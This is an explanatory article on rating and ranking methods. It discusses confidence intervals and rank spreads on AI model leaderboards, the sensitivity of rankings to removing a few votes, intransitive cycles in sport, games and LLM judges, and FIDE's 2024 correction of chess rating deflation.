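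Glickman illustrates an extended version of the system with an invented tournament in which two players with similar ratings each score half a point. The player rated 2,265 with an RD of 70 loses 54 points, while the player rated 2,255 with an RD of 200 loses 173. Glicko-2, the version from 2000, also raises a rating's uncertainty after results that don't fit it, because the player may have suddenly improved. Chess.com uses Glicko, and *How do ratings work on Chess.com* explains that Chess.com has no way to tell whether an absent player has been practising elsewhere.

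AI leaderboards have good reason to state the uncertainty of each rating, but not to increase it while a model is absent. A model with fixed weights doesn't change, so a month without battles is no reason to be less certain of its rating. The growth formula could suit a hosted model that its company may be updating, since old votes might then apply to a different system.

### Calculating a confidence interval

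Glicko updates its estimate of uncertainty as results come in. An organiser who fits all the results together can calculate uncertainty at the end, traditionally by resampling, also called bootstrapping. A computer draws 10,000 votes at random from a record of 10,000, putting each back before drawing the next, so some votes appear several times and others not at all. It calculates ratings from this new set, then repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of a model's ratings is its confidence interval.

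In July 2025 Arena replaced resampling with a formula based on the central limit theorem. One vote among thousands barely moves a rating, so the total error is close to a sum of many small independent effects, and such a sum follows a normal curve. The formula calculates the curve's width from the sizes of these effects. Arena found that the new intervals closely matched the resampled ones and took a fraction of the time to compute.

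For example, if model A wins 600 of 1,000 battles against model B, the gap between their ratings is 70 points. Resampling the battles would produce win rates mostly between 57% and 63%, which correspond to gaps of 49 to 93 points. The formula gives a standard error of 11.2 points and nearly the same interval, 48 to 92. Arena also began reweighting battles that month, and the formula took the weights into account.

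In their simplest form, both methods ignore the correlation between votes by the same person. Resampling whole groups of related votes accounts for this correlation. *DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026), a benchmark in which language models build interactive data dashboards, resamples whole tasks because comparisons on the same task are related. Arena could resample voters instead, keeping each person's votes together.

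Even correct intervals sometimes miss. Among 422 models with 95% intervals, about 21 would be expected to have a true rating outside their interval.

### Raw rank and rank spread

Arena now publishes a raw rank for each model, which is simply its place in the list of scores, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. The best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above the model's lower limit. Suppose three models have these scores:

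| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,510 | 1,505 to 1,515 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1,503 | 1,497 to 1,509 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1,495 | 1,490 to 1,500 | 3 | 2 to 3 |

No interval lies entirely above B's, so B could be first. A and C both have upper limits above B's lower limit of 1,497, so B could also be third. C can't be first, because A's whole interval is above C's.

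Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can be misleading. Models A and C count as tied because both spreads include second place, even though their intervals don't overlap and A is clearly ahead. For comparing two particular models, their intervals are a better guide than their rank spreads.

Two models' ratings can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If each rating has an interval of ±5 points and the errors are independent, the interval for the difference is about ±7 points, because independent errors partly cancel. A gap of 8 points would then be statistically significant, although the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 10. The most reliable figure would be an interval for the difference itself, which a leaderboard could calculate for any pair a reader selects.

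### Whether the formula changes the order

For DashArena, Wang and Deng ranked eight sets of dashboards, one from each of seven language models and one made by people. A small AI judge supplied 3,325 usable comparisons on 120 tasks. The Bradley-Terry model, a Thurstonian model and average win rates all put the eight sets in the same order.

Other choices had more effect. Giving each topic equal weight swapped DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose intervals overlapped, and leaving out one topic moved some entries by up to two places. A different AI judge, used on a smaller sample, reversed two of the 28 pairs. Wang and Deng also ranked the entries using random subsets of the tasks. Compared with the full ranking, subsets of 25 tasks reversed an average of 2.7 pairs and subsets of 100 tasks reversed 0.8. The subsets of 100 always gave the same top three, but this is a fairly weak test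 because each contained five sixths of the tasks.

Win rates work well only when the entries face opponents of similar strength. A model that wins 60% of its battles against opponents rated 1,500 has a rating of about 1,570, while one that wins 70% against opponents rated 1,300 has a rating of about 1,447. Ranking them by win rate would put the weaker model first. On a leaderboard with uneven pairings, the organiser needs a statistical model that accounts for the opponents' strength, such as the Bradley-Terry or Thurstonian model.

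### Removing a handful of votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues tested how far a ranking depends on individual votes in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). They estimated how much removing each vote would shift the gap between two closely ranked models. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings to confirm the change. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

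Both votes were losses by one of these versions to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Unexpected results affect a rating the most. If a model is 400 points stronger than its opponent, its expected score is 0.91, so removing a loss improves its record by 0.91 of a win relative to expectations, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent. Huang and colleagues had another AI model examine the two votes, and it judged both untypical of users' preferences. They aren't necessarily mistakes, since a model 400 points weaker should win about one battle in eleven.

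In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) repeated the test and added others, such as reversing votes instead of removing them. The table shows how many targeted changes it took to replace the leader in each study. For MT-Bench, experts compared six models on a set of 80 carefully designed questions.

| Data | Comparisons | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
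|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Both studies use approximate methods to choose the votes, so they may miss a smaller set that would also work. Where their counts differ, the lower one is the better guide, provided that both studies prepared the data in the same way. The count of 179 removals for WebDev Arena, a leaderboard for building web pages, looks too high because a smaller set was missed. In the other datasets, replacing the leader took about twice as many removals as reversals, so WebDev Arena's 12 reversals would suggest about 24 removals.

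These are worst cases, because the researchers picked the votes that mattered most. Huang and colleagues also removed 1% of the comparisons at random, 100 times for each dataset. The Arena leader kept first place in 77% of the trials, and in 97% when they removed only 0.1%. In each of the other datasets, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials.

### What the removals show

The random removals show roughly how small the Arena leader's lead was. Removing a random 1% of the votes typically shifts the gap between two models by a tenth of its standard error. The leader stayed first in 77% of those trials, so its lead must have been about 0.07 standard errors. The trials with 0.1% removed give an estimate of 0.06. With a lead that small, and no other information, the chance that the leader was really the better model was about 53%. An ordinary confidence interval would also have shown that the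 top two models were practically tied.

Expressing the removals as a percentage of all votes makes the result sound more alarming than it is. If two closely matched models have each had n battles, overturning a lead of z standard errors takes at most about z√(2n) removals. For example, if two Text Arena models have each had 40,000 battles and one has a statistically significant lead of 1.96 standard errors, removing about 550 well-chosen votes would erase that lead. Those votes are 0.006% of the leaderboard's 9.2 million. The percentage is tiny because most votes concern other models and the number of removals needed grows only with the square root of the number of votes.

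The size of GPT-4's lead explains MT-Bench's greater robustness better than its expert judges and carefully designed questions, the reasons Huang and colleagues suggest. Their reasons are less convincing as a general explanation because removing 17 of 109,892 basketball results changes the leading team, even though no judges vote on who wins a game. If 92 removals is close to the minimum needed to change the leader on MT-Bench, GPT-4 led the runner-up by at least about two standard errors. Better judges might reveal a lead of that size sooner, but they couldn't create it if the two models were equally good.

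Accounting for confidence intervals makes rankings harder, but not impossible, to overturn. Before Arena introduced rank spreads, it ranked each model at 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so several models could share first place. Changing which models shared first place took 29 removals instead of two. Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter condition at one chosen place in each ranking, requiring the lower model to end with its whole interval above that of the model it overtook. Across the datasets, this took about 13 times as many changes on average as reversing the order of the two scores. For 22nd place on Arena, it took 19 removals instead of two. Judging by the standard errors, two models with an average number of battles would need at least 75 removals, so at least one of these two models probably had very few votes.

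Small changes also leave most of the ranking intact. Reversing 30 carefully chosen battle results changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models in the Arena data, and random changes had almost no effect. Removing one influential model and all its battles, about 6% of the total, had a much larger effect, moving 28 models in the ranking, one of them by ten places. This supports Arena's practice of keeping retired models' battles in the calculation.

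Most of the evidence from removing votes therefore shows only that the leading models were nearly equal. A single vote has limited influence in the Bradley-Terry model, so a few votes cannot overturn a lead of several standard errors between models with thousands of battles each. However, a few people might overturn such a lead if they voted often enough. A handful of very active users could have cast all 550 votes removed in the Text Arena example. Arena could test for this by removing every vote from the most influential users, rather than selecting votes individually.

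## Checking for cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of ratings fits the results, however many votes there are. The usual calculations still give each item a rating, so an organiser has to look for cycles in the results themselves and work out what causes them.

### Three causes of cycles

A single judge can produce a cycle. A taster who can hardly tell three sauces apart will sometimes do so by chance, and repeating the comparisons will usually give a different result. Other cycles recur when the comparisons are repeated. Suppose answer A gets 82% of its facts right in 100 words, B gets 86% right in 200 words and C gets 90% right in 300 words. A judge who picks the more accurate answer, but picks the shorter one when the accuracy gap is below five percentage points, will always prefer A to B and B to C,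 because each gap is four points. The same judge will always prefer C to A, because that gap is eight points.

Groups of judges can also produce a cycle when every member is consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem for elections in the eighteenth century. Here it is with 300 consumers and three sauces:

| Consumers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
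| 100 students | A | B | C |
| 100 parents | B | C | A |
| 100 pensioners | C | A | B |

A beats B by 200 votes to 100, because the students and the pensioners prefer A. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Recruiting more people in the same proportions does not remove the cycle. With these three sets of preferences, it disappears only if one group makes up more than half of the panel. On a leaderboard, types of request can have the same effect as the groups, with one ranking of the models for coding, another for writing and a third for translation.

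In sport, a cycle can also come from a match-up between styles of play. One tennis player's serve may trouble a particular opponent more than it troubles better players. This requires competitors to affect each other's performance. Sauces don't do this, and neither do the models in an Arena battle, since each writes its answer without seeing the other's. A real cycle among AI models on such a site must therefore come from the judges, the requests or the variation in each model's answers.

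An organiser can often tell these causes apart. A cycle that changes when the same judges repeat the comparisons is probably noise. One that disappears when each group of judges or type of request is analysed separately comes from differences between those groups or types. If the cycle remains after both checks, the judges may be applying a rule like the one about length and accuracy or, in sport, some playing styles may really be effective against others.

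### Counting circular triads

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed measuring inconsistency by counting circular triads, sets of three items whose results form a cycle. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, point out that if every pair has a winner, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Results without circular triads therefore fit a single order perfectly.

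If each of n items meets every other item once and item i wins a_i times, the number of circular triads is

d = C(n,3) − the sum of C(a_i,2) over all items

There are C(n,3) possible triples of n items. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item with a_i wins does so in C(a_i,2) = a_i(a_i − 1)/2 triples, so adding these up over all items and subtracting the total from C(n,3) gives the number of cycles.

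Suppose a taster prefers five sauces in alphabetical order, except that E beats A.

| Sauce | Beats | Wins (a) | C(a,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | A | 1 | 0 |

There are 10 triples and the last column adds up to 7, so d is 3. The circular triads are ABE, ACE and ADE, which all come from the one odd result.

Kendall and Babington Smith's consistency coefficient is 1 − d/m, where d is the number of circular triads and m is the largest number possible, so a score of 1 means no cycles. For n items, m is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. For five sauces m is 5, so the taster, with three circular triads, scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

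A judge who flips a coin for every pair will, on average, produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible results for a triple are cycles. With five sauces, that is an average of 2.5 cycles, but 12% of coin-flippers would produce none. Having no cycles with five sauces is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell them apart. With seven sauces, only about one coin-flipper in 400 would produce no cycles.

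Upsets produce cycles even when the items have a true order. In one model that Chatterjee and Bhattacharya analyse, the better item wins every comparison with the same probability p, and the expected share of triples that form a cycle is p(1 − p). This share is 19% if the better item wins three times in four, and 9% if it wins nine times in ten.

Some cycles can arise by chance, so a raw count of them needs a benchmark. The organiser can fit the Bradley-Terry model, use the fitted ratings to simulate the results many times with the actual number of comparisons per pair, and count the cycles in each simulation. If the real results contain more cycles than nearly all the simulations, chance is an unlikely explanation.

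### How a cycle makes ratings depend on the schedule

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three, as in the sauce example. If all pairs meet equally often, each competitor wins half its games and the Bradley-Terry model rates all three equal. If A and B instead play 800 games and each of the other pairs plays 100, A wins about 567 of its 900 games, because most of them are against B. The model then rates A about 49 points above C, and C about 49 points above B.

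| Pair that plays 800 games | First | Second, 49 points behind | Third, 98 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | C | B |
| B and C | B | A | C |
| C and A | C | B | A |

An organiser could put any of the three first by changing only the schedule. More games in the same proportions would narrow the confidence intervals without changing the order. The ratings in the first row also imply that A beats C in 57% of their games, but A wins 33%.

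Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that, unless the true log-odds for every pair are differences between the players' ratings, at least two schedules lead to different long-run Elo ratings. Their proof uses schedules in which only one chain of games connects any two players. When each win in the cycle has odds of 2 to 1, the corresponding rating gap is about 120 points. If only A–B and B–C games take place, A therefore ends up about 241 points above C. If only B–C and C–A games take place, C ends up about 120 points above A.

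Hamilton and colleagues also show that any fixed schedule that connects all the players has exactly one set of final ratings. The ratings can therefore look stable and still depend on the schedule. If the organiser keeps choosing pairs according to the current ratings, the ratings may never settle.

Weighting the pairs equally, much as Arena's reweighting does, restores the three-way tie, but equal ratings predict that each side has a 50% chance of winning every game. Someone who wants to know whether A beats B would learn more from the games between A and B.

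Ratings can put competitors in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, describe a player who narrowly beats two opponents, one of whom beats the other easily. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 in 55% of games, and player 2 beats player 3 in 95%. If every pair plays the same number of games, the Bradley-Terry model puts player 2 about 77 Elo points above player 1, because player 2 has more wins. An organiser who checks only for cycles would miss this error.

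### How common cycles are in sport and games

*Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (Clegg and Cartlidge, 2025) gives a famous example. Rafael Nadal won 24 of 40 matches against Roger Federer, Federer won 19 of 21 against Nikolay Davydenko, and Davydenko won 6 of 11 against Nadal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two records imply that Nadal should beat Davydenko 93% of the time. Davydenko's chance of winning six or more of 11 matches would then be less than 1 in 10,000. A single scale clearly fits these players badly, even allowing for the fact that people remember this trio because it is unusual. The evidence for an actual cycle is much weaker, because a record of 6 to 5 hardly shows that Davydenko was the true favourite against Nadal.

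Clegg and Cartlidge used about 20,000 top-level matches each for men and women, played from 2012 to 2025. About 12.4% of the men's triads and 13.9% of the women's were cyclic. A single match can decide who leads a pair, so many of these cycles must come from upsets. By the p(1 − p) formula, upsets alone would produce these shares if the weaker player led in 14% of the men's pairs and 17% of the women's. Forecasts of single matches are wrong about a third of the time, so these upset rates are plausible. The counts therefore don't show that tennis has more cycles than chance would produce.

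Clegg and Cartlidge built a neural network that can represent cycles, and it predicted 65.7% of tennis matches correctly, no better than a version of the Elo system. Combining the two forecasts was significantly better than using Elo alone, so the Elo ratings leave out something about particular match-ups. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) reports another test on tennis data, in which the Bradley-Terry model predicted 65.8% of results correctly and a model that allows cycles predicted 65.2%. If there are few real cycles, the extra parameters in a model that allows them mostly fit noise.

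Bertrand and colleagues studied more than 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. When they used only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, their method found a consistent order. The order was less clear when pairs had played fewer games, as one would expect if much of the apparent inconsistency were noise. StarCraft II looked less consistent than chess even among pairs with more than 200 games, which fits a game where players choose armies that counter one another.

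Chess may have cycles. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) looks for them in human games from two chess sites, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) lists human chess among the games that lack a consistent order.

How often cycles occur may also depend on the level of play. For *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues created about 1,000 computer players for each of several games, including some players that tried to lose. The results, together with data from StarCraft II and other games, suggested that cycles are most common among players of middling strength and rare among the strongest and weakest, a pattern they compare to the shape of a spinning top. They explain that mediocre players can have many different weaknesses for particular opponents to exploit, while the best have few. The computer players were chosen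 to cover a wide range of strategies, so the results don't show how often cycles occur among people.

Bradley's taste test of four variations had no cycles. Variation 2 beat each of the others, and variations 3 and 4 both beat variation 1. Nobody tasted 3 against 4, but neither result could have completed a cycle. With only four items, this is weak evidence about food in general.

### How common cycles are among AI judges

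Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two OpenAI models as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally compares every model with one fixed baseline. They chose four sets of three models, some similar in ability and some far apart, and counted the prompts on which each judge's preferences were inconsistent. They gave each judge every pair of answers in both orders and averaged its preferences.

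The table compares the results with tennis. Its last column gives the upset rate that would produce the same share of cycles if there were a true order, calculated with the p(1 − p) formula and ignoring ties.

| Results | Cyclic triples | Upset rate that would explain them |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | 21% to 23% | 30% to 35% |
| Women's tennis | 13.9% | 17% |
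| Men's tennis | 12.4% | 14% |
| GPT-4-Turbo as judge | 4% to 8% | 4% to 9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was only slightly more consistent than random choice. On more than 96% of prompts, at least one of its preferences changed when the answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate was highest, at 8.5%, when all three models had similar ability, which is also when chance has the most influence. However, some of its cycles occurred on prompts where the order of the answers made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs when the answers are similar in quality.

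Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over both orders of each pair of answers produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than choosing one order at random. Giving the judge a checklist helped slightly. Asking it to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but increased the number of cycles, and letting it declare ties made both problems worse. Both judges tested are several generations old as of late 2026, so their rates are a poor guide to current models.

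The cycles largely cancelled out over the whole benchmark. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and found no cycles in the overall win rates. A single rating scale still didn't fit the results exactly. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level with each other, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of its comparisons and GPT-4o won 68%, a discrepancy of 33 rating points.

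Discrepancies like this matter if every model is compared with only one baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Comparing all the models with one another and fitting the Bradley-Terry model raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.950 to 0.964, after adjusting for answer length.

Another response is to discard the results with the most cycles. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, took the 80 MT-Bench questions and had an AI model write four paraphrases of each. For every version, including the original, an AI judge compared the answers of 20 models in all 190 pairs. In each of eight subject categories, Huang and colleagues then kept the 25 versions with the fewest short cycles and dropped the other 25.

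This raised the average rank correlation with Arena from about 0.86 to 0.89 with GPT-5 as the judge, and from about 0.83 to 0.86 with a smaller open model. Each judge's ranking improved in five of the eight categories. The comparison with Arena is rough because five of the categories had no exact equivalent there. For example, Huang and colleagues compared the roleplay ranking with Arena's ranking for conversations of several turns.

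Fewer cycles don't guarantee a more accurate ranking, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because a biased judge can be perfectly consistent. Dropping prompts that produce cycles could also remove the questions on which answers have different strengths, making a single scale look more suitable than it is. But even without filtering, the Bradley-Terry model predicted new comparisons slightly better than each pair's past win rate did. For these 20 models, cycles were too infrequent to outweigh the benefit of a simple model.

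Arena has too few human votes per pair to test most triples of models individually. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's lead over A must add up to zero. With Arena's average of about 103 votes per pair, and ignoring ties, the standard error of this sum is about 59 rating points. If each model in a cycle beat the next equally often, that rate would have to be about 58% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the cycle. Arena's 422 models also form more than 12 million triples, so testing them all at the 5% level would produce about 600,000 false positives.

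Bakshi and colleagues found that direct and indirect odds agree closely for unrelated models on Arena. This is reassuring, but the result is an average over many pairs, so deviations in opposite directions could cancel out.

### Separate rankings and richer models

If a cycle comes from disagreement between groups, ranking the items separately for each group removes it. In the sauce example, each group of consumers has a clear order. Separate rankings are also more useful to readers, since a pensioner has little reason to care about an average that includes students. But they are less precise, because splitting the votes into three equal groups makes each confidence interval about 1.7 times as wide. The organiser also has to know which groups to separate.

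A mixture model estimates the groups from the votes. As Fang and colleagues describe it, each hidden group has its own Bradley-Terry ratings, and the overall chance that A beats B is the average of the groups' chances, weighted by group size. They call such models "notoriously difficult to analyze", partly because different groupings may explain the same results. Several votes from each identified voter would help, because they would show which preferences occur together. Without them, outsiders studying Arena would have to rely on other clues, such as the type of request.

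Another approach is to give each item more than one number. Bertrand and colleagues use two, u and v, and predict that

log-odds of A beating B = u(A) × v(B) − v(A) × u(B)

If v is 1 for everyone, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle centred on the origin, with u and v as their coordinates, the formula can exactly reproduce the cycle in which each beats the next two times in three. When every v is positive, u/v puts the items in a consistent order, and v measures how reliably an item beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones.

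Bertrand and colleagues' method predicted results better than the Elo system on many games between computer players, especially those with strong cycles. On randomly generated results, adding parameters made predictions worse. For 422 models, the method needs 844 numbers instead of 422, and if the models form cycles, those numbers don't give a ranking to publish.

An organiser can keep the single ranking and report how much of the results it doesn't capture. Hamilton and colleagues describe the Hodge decomposition, which splits the results into a ranking part and a cyclic part. Suppose A leads B by 150 points in their direct results, B leads C by 90 and C leads A by 60. Around the cycle, the leads add up to 300 points, so the cyclic part is 100 points for each pair.

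| Pair | Direct lead | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| B over C | 90 | −10 | 100 |
| C over A | 60 | −40 | 100 |

The ranking part puts A first, C 40 points behind A and B 10 points behind C, even though B beats C directly. The cyclic part accounts for 88% of the total sum of squares, and a reader who saw that figure would know not to trust the order.

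This method works best when every pair has many results. With 422 models, the ranking part has 421 degrees of freedom and the cyclic part has 88,410, so nearly all the random error falls in the cyclic part. A large cyclic share would therefore be weak evidence of real cycles until the organiser had compared it with simulations that contain none.

### Near-copies and ratings that resist them

Adding near-copies of an entrant can change everyone's ratings if the results contain cycles. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* lists this among the weaknesses of the Elo system. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, the Bradley-Terry model rates all three equal. Adding a second copy of B to a full round robin gives A two opponents it tends to beat and C two it tends to lose to. The model then puts A about 29 points above both copies of B, and C about 29 points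 below them. With ten copies of B, these gaps grow to about 90 points.

If the results fitted the Bradley-Terry model exactly, adding copies of a model would not change the other ratings, apart from chance. Copies change the ratings here because they change how often each competitor meets a favourable opponent. Giving every pair equal weight doesn't prevent this, since each copy adds new pairs. Organisers therefore have another reason to care about cycles if one company submits many variants of a model.

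A method from game theory can keep copies from affecting the ratings. The organiser looks for a mixture of entrants that no single entrant can beat on average, and rates each entrant by its expected result against that mixture. For the three-way cycle, the mixture is a third each of A, B and C, and every entrant scores 50% against it. If B has a copy, the two versions share B's third and all the scores stay the same. Marris and colleagues' deviation ratings, also based on game theory, don't change when someone enters copies either.

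Such ratings can depend heavily on a few close results. If one model beats each of the others, even by 51 to 49, the mixture described above consists of that model alone, and every other model's score comes from its results against that one. When the top models on a leaderboard are only a few points apart, a small change in the votes could replace the whole mixture. Organisers would need many direct comparisons among the top models to make these ratings stable.

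Lanctot and colleagues' Soft Condorcet Optimization, which draws on voting theory, instead searches for ratings whose order contradicts as few comparisons as possible. This helps with the player who narrowly beats both opponents but has fewer wins in total. With 100 games per pair, putting that player first contradicts 95 results, while the Bradley-Terry order contradicts 105. But for the even cycle of A, B and C, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB all contradict the same number of results, so someone who needs a single winner would have to decide which judges or tasks matter most.

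## Keeping ratings comparable over time

Even when a single scale fits the results, its numbers can change meaning from year to year. Expected scores depend only on the gaps between ratings, so game results cannot determine where zero is, and the organiser has to choose it. Comparisons over time also depend on how well games connect the players. Players from 1980 and 2020 are connected mainly through chains of people whose careers overlapped.

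A given rating gap should also imply the same odds everywhere on the scale. For example, a player rated 1,658 should have the same odds against one rated 1,398 as a player rated 2,658 has against one rated 2,398 (Krunic, 2024, *Will it become fair enough?*). Both gaps are 260 points, so the stronger player should score about 82% in each case.

Rating drift can be a shift or a stretch. In a shift, all ratings rise or fall together. Predictions stay correct, but a rating of 2,500 no longer means the same strength as it did ten years earlier. In a stretch, the gaps between ratings grow but the differences in strength do not. A stretch is visible in the results because favourites score less than the formula predicts.

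### How chess ratings spread too far apart

In 2023 FIDE asked the statistician Jeff Sonas to check how well its rating system was working. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, Sonas (2024) compared expected and actual scores in five years of rated games. Players rated 200 points above their opponents scored 68%. The formula predicts 76% for that gap, and 68% for a gap of only 131 points. With K = 20, a player who was always rated 200 points above the opponent would lose about 16 points over ten games without playing any worse than usual.

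Sonas also calculated performance ratings, the ratings that would have matched the players' actual scores. The table shows some of the results against opponents rated about 1,400.

| Published rating | Performance rating |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,144 |
| 1,100 | 1,197 |
| 2,000 | 1,731 |
| 2,200 | 1,865 |

Players rated 1,000 and 2,000 performed as if their ratings were only 587 points apart. Sonas measured the spread in eight or ten ways, and each time the real gaps in this range were about 60% of the published ones. Fifteen years earlier, favourites were already scoring less than their ratings predicted, and the shortfall grew in each later period.

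Some shortfall is inevitable because ratings contain random error, and players at the top of a list have had more good luck than most. But this effect is small. If published ratings have a standard deviation of 300 points and a typical random error of 60, a published gap of 200 points corresponds to a real gap of about 192.

Age could be a more serious explanation. Juniors are often better than their ratings because they are improving, and older players are often worse because they are declining, so games between them would be closer than the ratings imply. After feedback from the grandmaster Bartlomiej Macieja, Sonas (2023) looked for an age range in which neither effect dominated, in a supplemental report with the same title. Players aged 20 to 38 scored 55.2% in 2015–2021, which matched their expected score. Sonas used games within this group to measure the stretch without the effect of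 age, and maintained that ratings were too spread out for players of all ages.

### How newcomers pulled the ratings down

Sonas traces the problem mainly to the formula for a player's first rating. Suppose a newcomer with a true strength of 1,400 enters the list at 1,200 and has to gain 200 points to reach the correct rating. If everyone has the same K, the newcomer's opponents lose 200 points between them, although none of them has become weaker. With FIDE's K of 40 for newcomers and 20 for most established players, the opponents lose 100. They are now slightly underrated, so they take points from their next opponents, and the loss spreads through the pool.

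From 2010 to 2013, the errors in first ratings roughly cancelled out. Newcomers who entered in the 1,100s gained an average of 22 points in their first 15 games, but those who entered above 2,000 lost points. Nearly half of all first ratings were between 1,600 and 1,899. From 2015, the most common first ratings were between 1,000 and 1,199, where newcomers gained the most, and there were too few overrated newcomers to offset those gains.

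This loss of points, or deflation, started at the bottom of the list. It reached the top last because the strongest players mostly play one another, so it widened the gap between strong and weak players' ratings as well as lowering ratings overall. Sonas points out that every January list since 2010 had between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated 2,200 or more, while the number of lower-rated players grew enormously. The steady count could also mean that few newcomers became masters. The favourites' low scores are better evidence of deflation, because a shortage of new masters would not cause them.

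### The 2024 reform

On 1 March 2024 FIDE gave every player rated between 1,000 and 2,000 a one-time increase:

increase = 0.4 × (2,000 − rating)

FIDE's formula multiplies the gap between any two ratings below 2,000 by 0.6, which matches Sonas's estimate, and keeps the players in the same order. A player rated 1,000 rose to 1,400, one rated 1,500 rose to 1,700 and one rated 1,950 rose to 1,970. TarjeiJS reports in *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change* that the adjustment affected about 85% of rated players.

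Sonas had estimated that deflation had removed about 110 million points from the system and that the increase would add about 70 million. He tested the plan by recalculating the ratings as if FIDE had introduced it in January 2022, then comparing expected and actual scores in the games of 2022 and 2023. The increase removed about two thirds of the discrepancy. Most of the rest remained because the plan did not change ratings above 2,000.

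To keep the problem from returning, FIDE also changed how players enter the list. FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) describes a new minimum rating of 1,400 and a new calculation of first ratings, which adds two hypothetical draws against opponents rated 1,800 to a newcomer's real results. FIDE also restored a cap on the rating gap counted between two players.

Suppose a newcomer scores one point in five games against opponents with an average rating of 1,500. A score of 20% corresponds to a gap of −241 points, which gives a rating of 1,259. With the two hypothetical draws, the newcomer has two points from seven games, and the opponents' average rises to 1,586. The new score of 29% corresponds to a gap of −159 points and a rating of about 1,427.

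The draws act as a prior estimate that the newcomer is an average player. They make up two sevenths of the evidence after five games, but would make up less than 4% after 50. A dozen years earlier, Sonas had suggested draws against opponents rated 1,600, but FIDE's officials worried that the number was arbitrary. Simulations later led him to 1,800, which is equivalent to 1,667 on the old scale. In the simulations, deflation also returned quickly if FIDE still allowed ratings below 1,400.

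The same rating now corresponded to a different playing strength, although no player had become stronger or weaker. The American federation, US Chess (2024), had to issue new formulas for converting FIDE ratings to its own scale, then found a mistake and applied the corrected formulas retroactively to 1 March. Organisers who used a fixed FIDE rating as the cutoff for a beginners' section would have had to change the cutoff too.

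### Whether the deflation returned

Otto Milvang, a Norwegian arbiter and a member of FIDE's Technical Commission, objected that the reform would reset the deflation without stopping it. In comments that TarjeiJS quotes, he argued that talented juniors would still gain rating points at the expense of established players. He also considered ratings just above any floor unreliable, because the floor divides players of similar strength into rated and unrated. He proposed removing the floor and regulating the ratings over the long term.

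Sonas had also acknowledged that when two improving juniors with the same K play each other, one gains exactly what the other loses, so their combined rating stays the same although both are getting stronger. Chess Scotland avoids this by adding points to a junior's rating before calculating the opponent's expected score, so two juniors with equal ratings both gain points if they draw. Sonas thought FIDE might eventually need a similar rule, although it would make the calculation more complicated.

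The floor caused trouble because players who fell below 1,400 became unrated, and the process for returning them to the list did not work correctly (FIDE, *Recent changes in rating calculations*, 2025). FIDE had to reprocess past results, which also slightly changed the ratings of some of those players' opponents.

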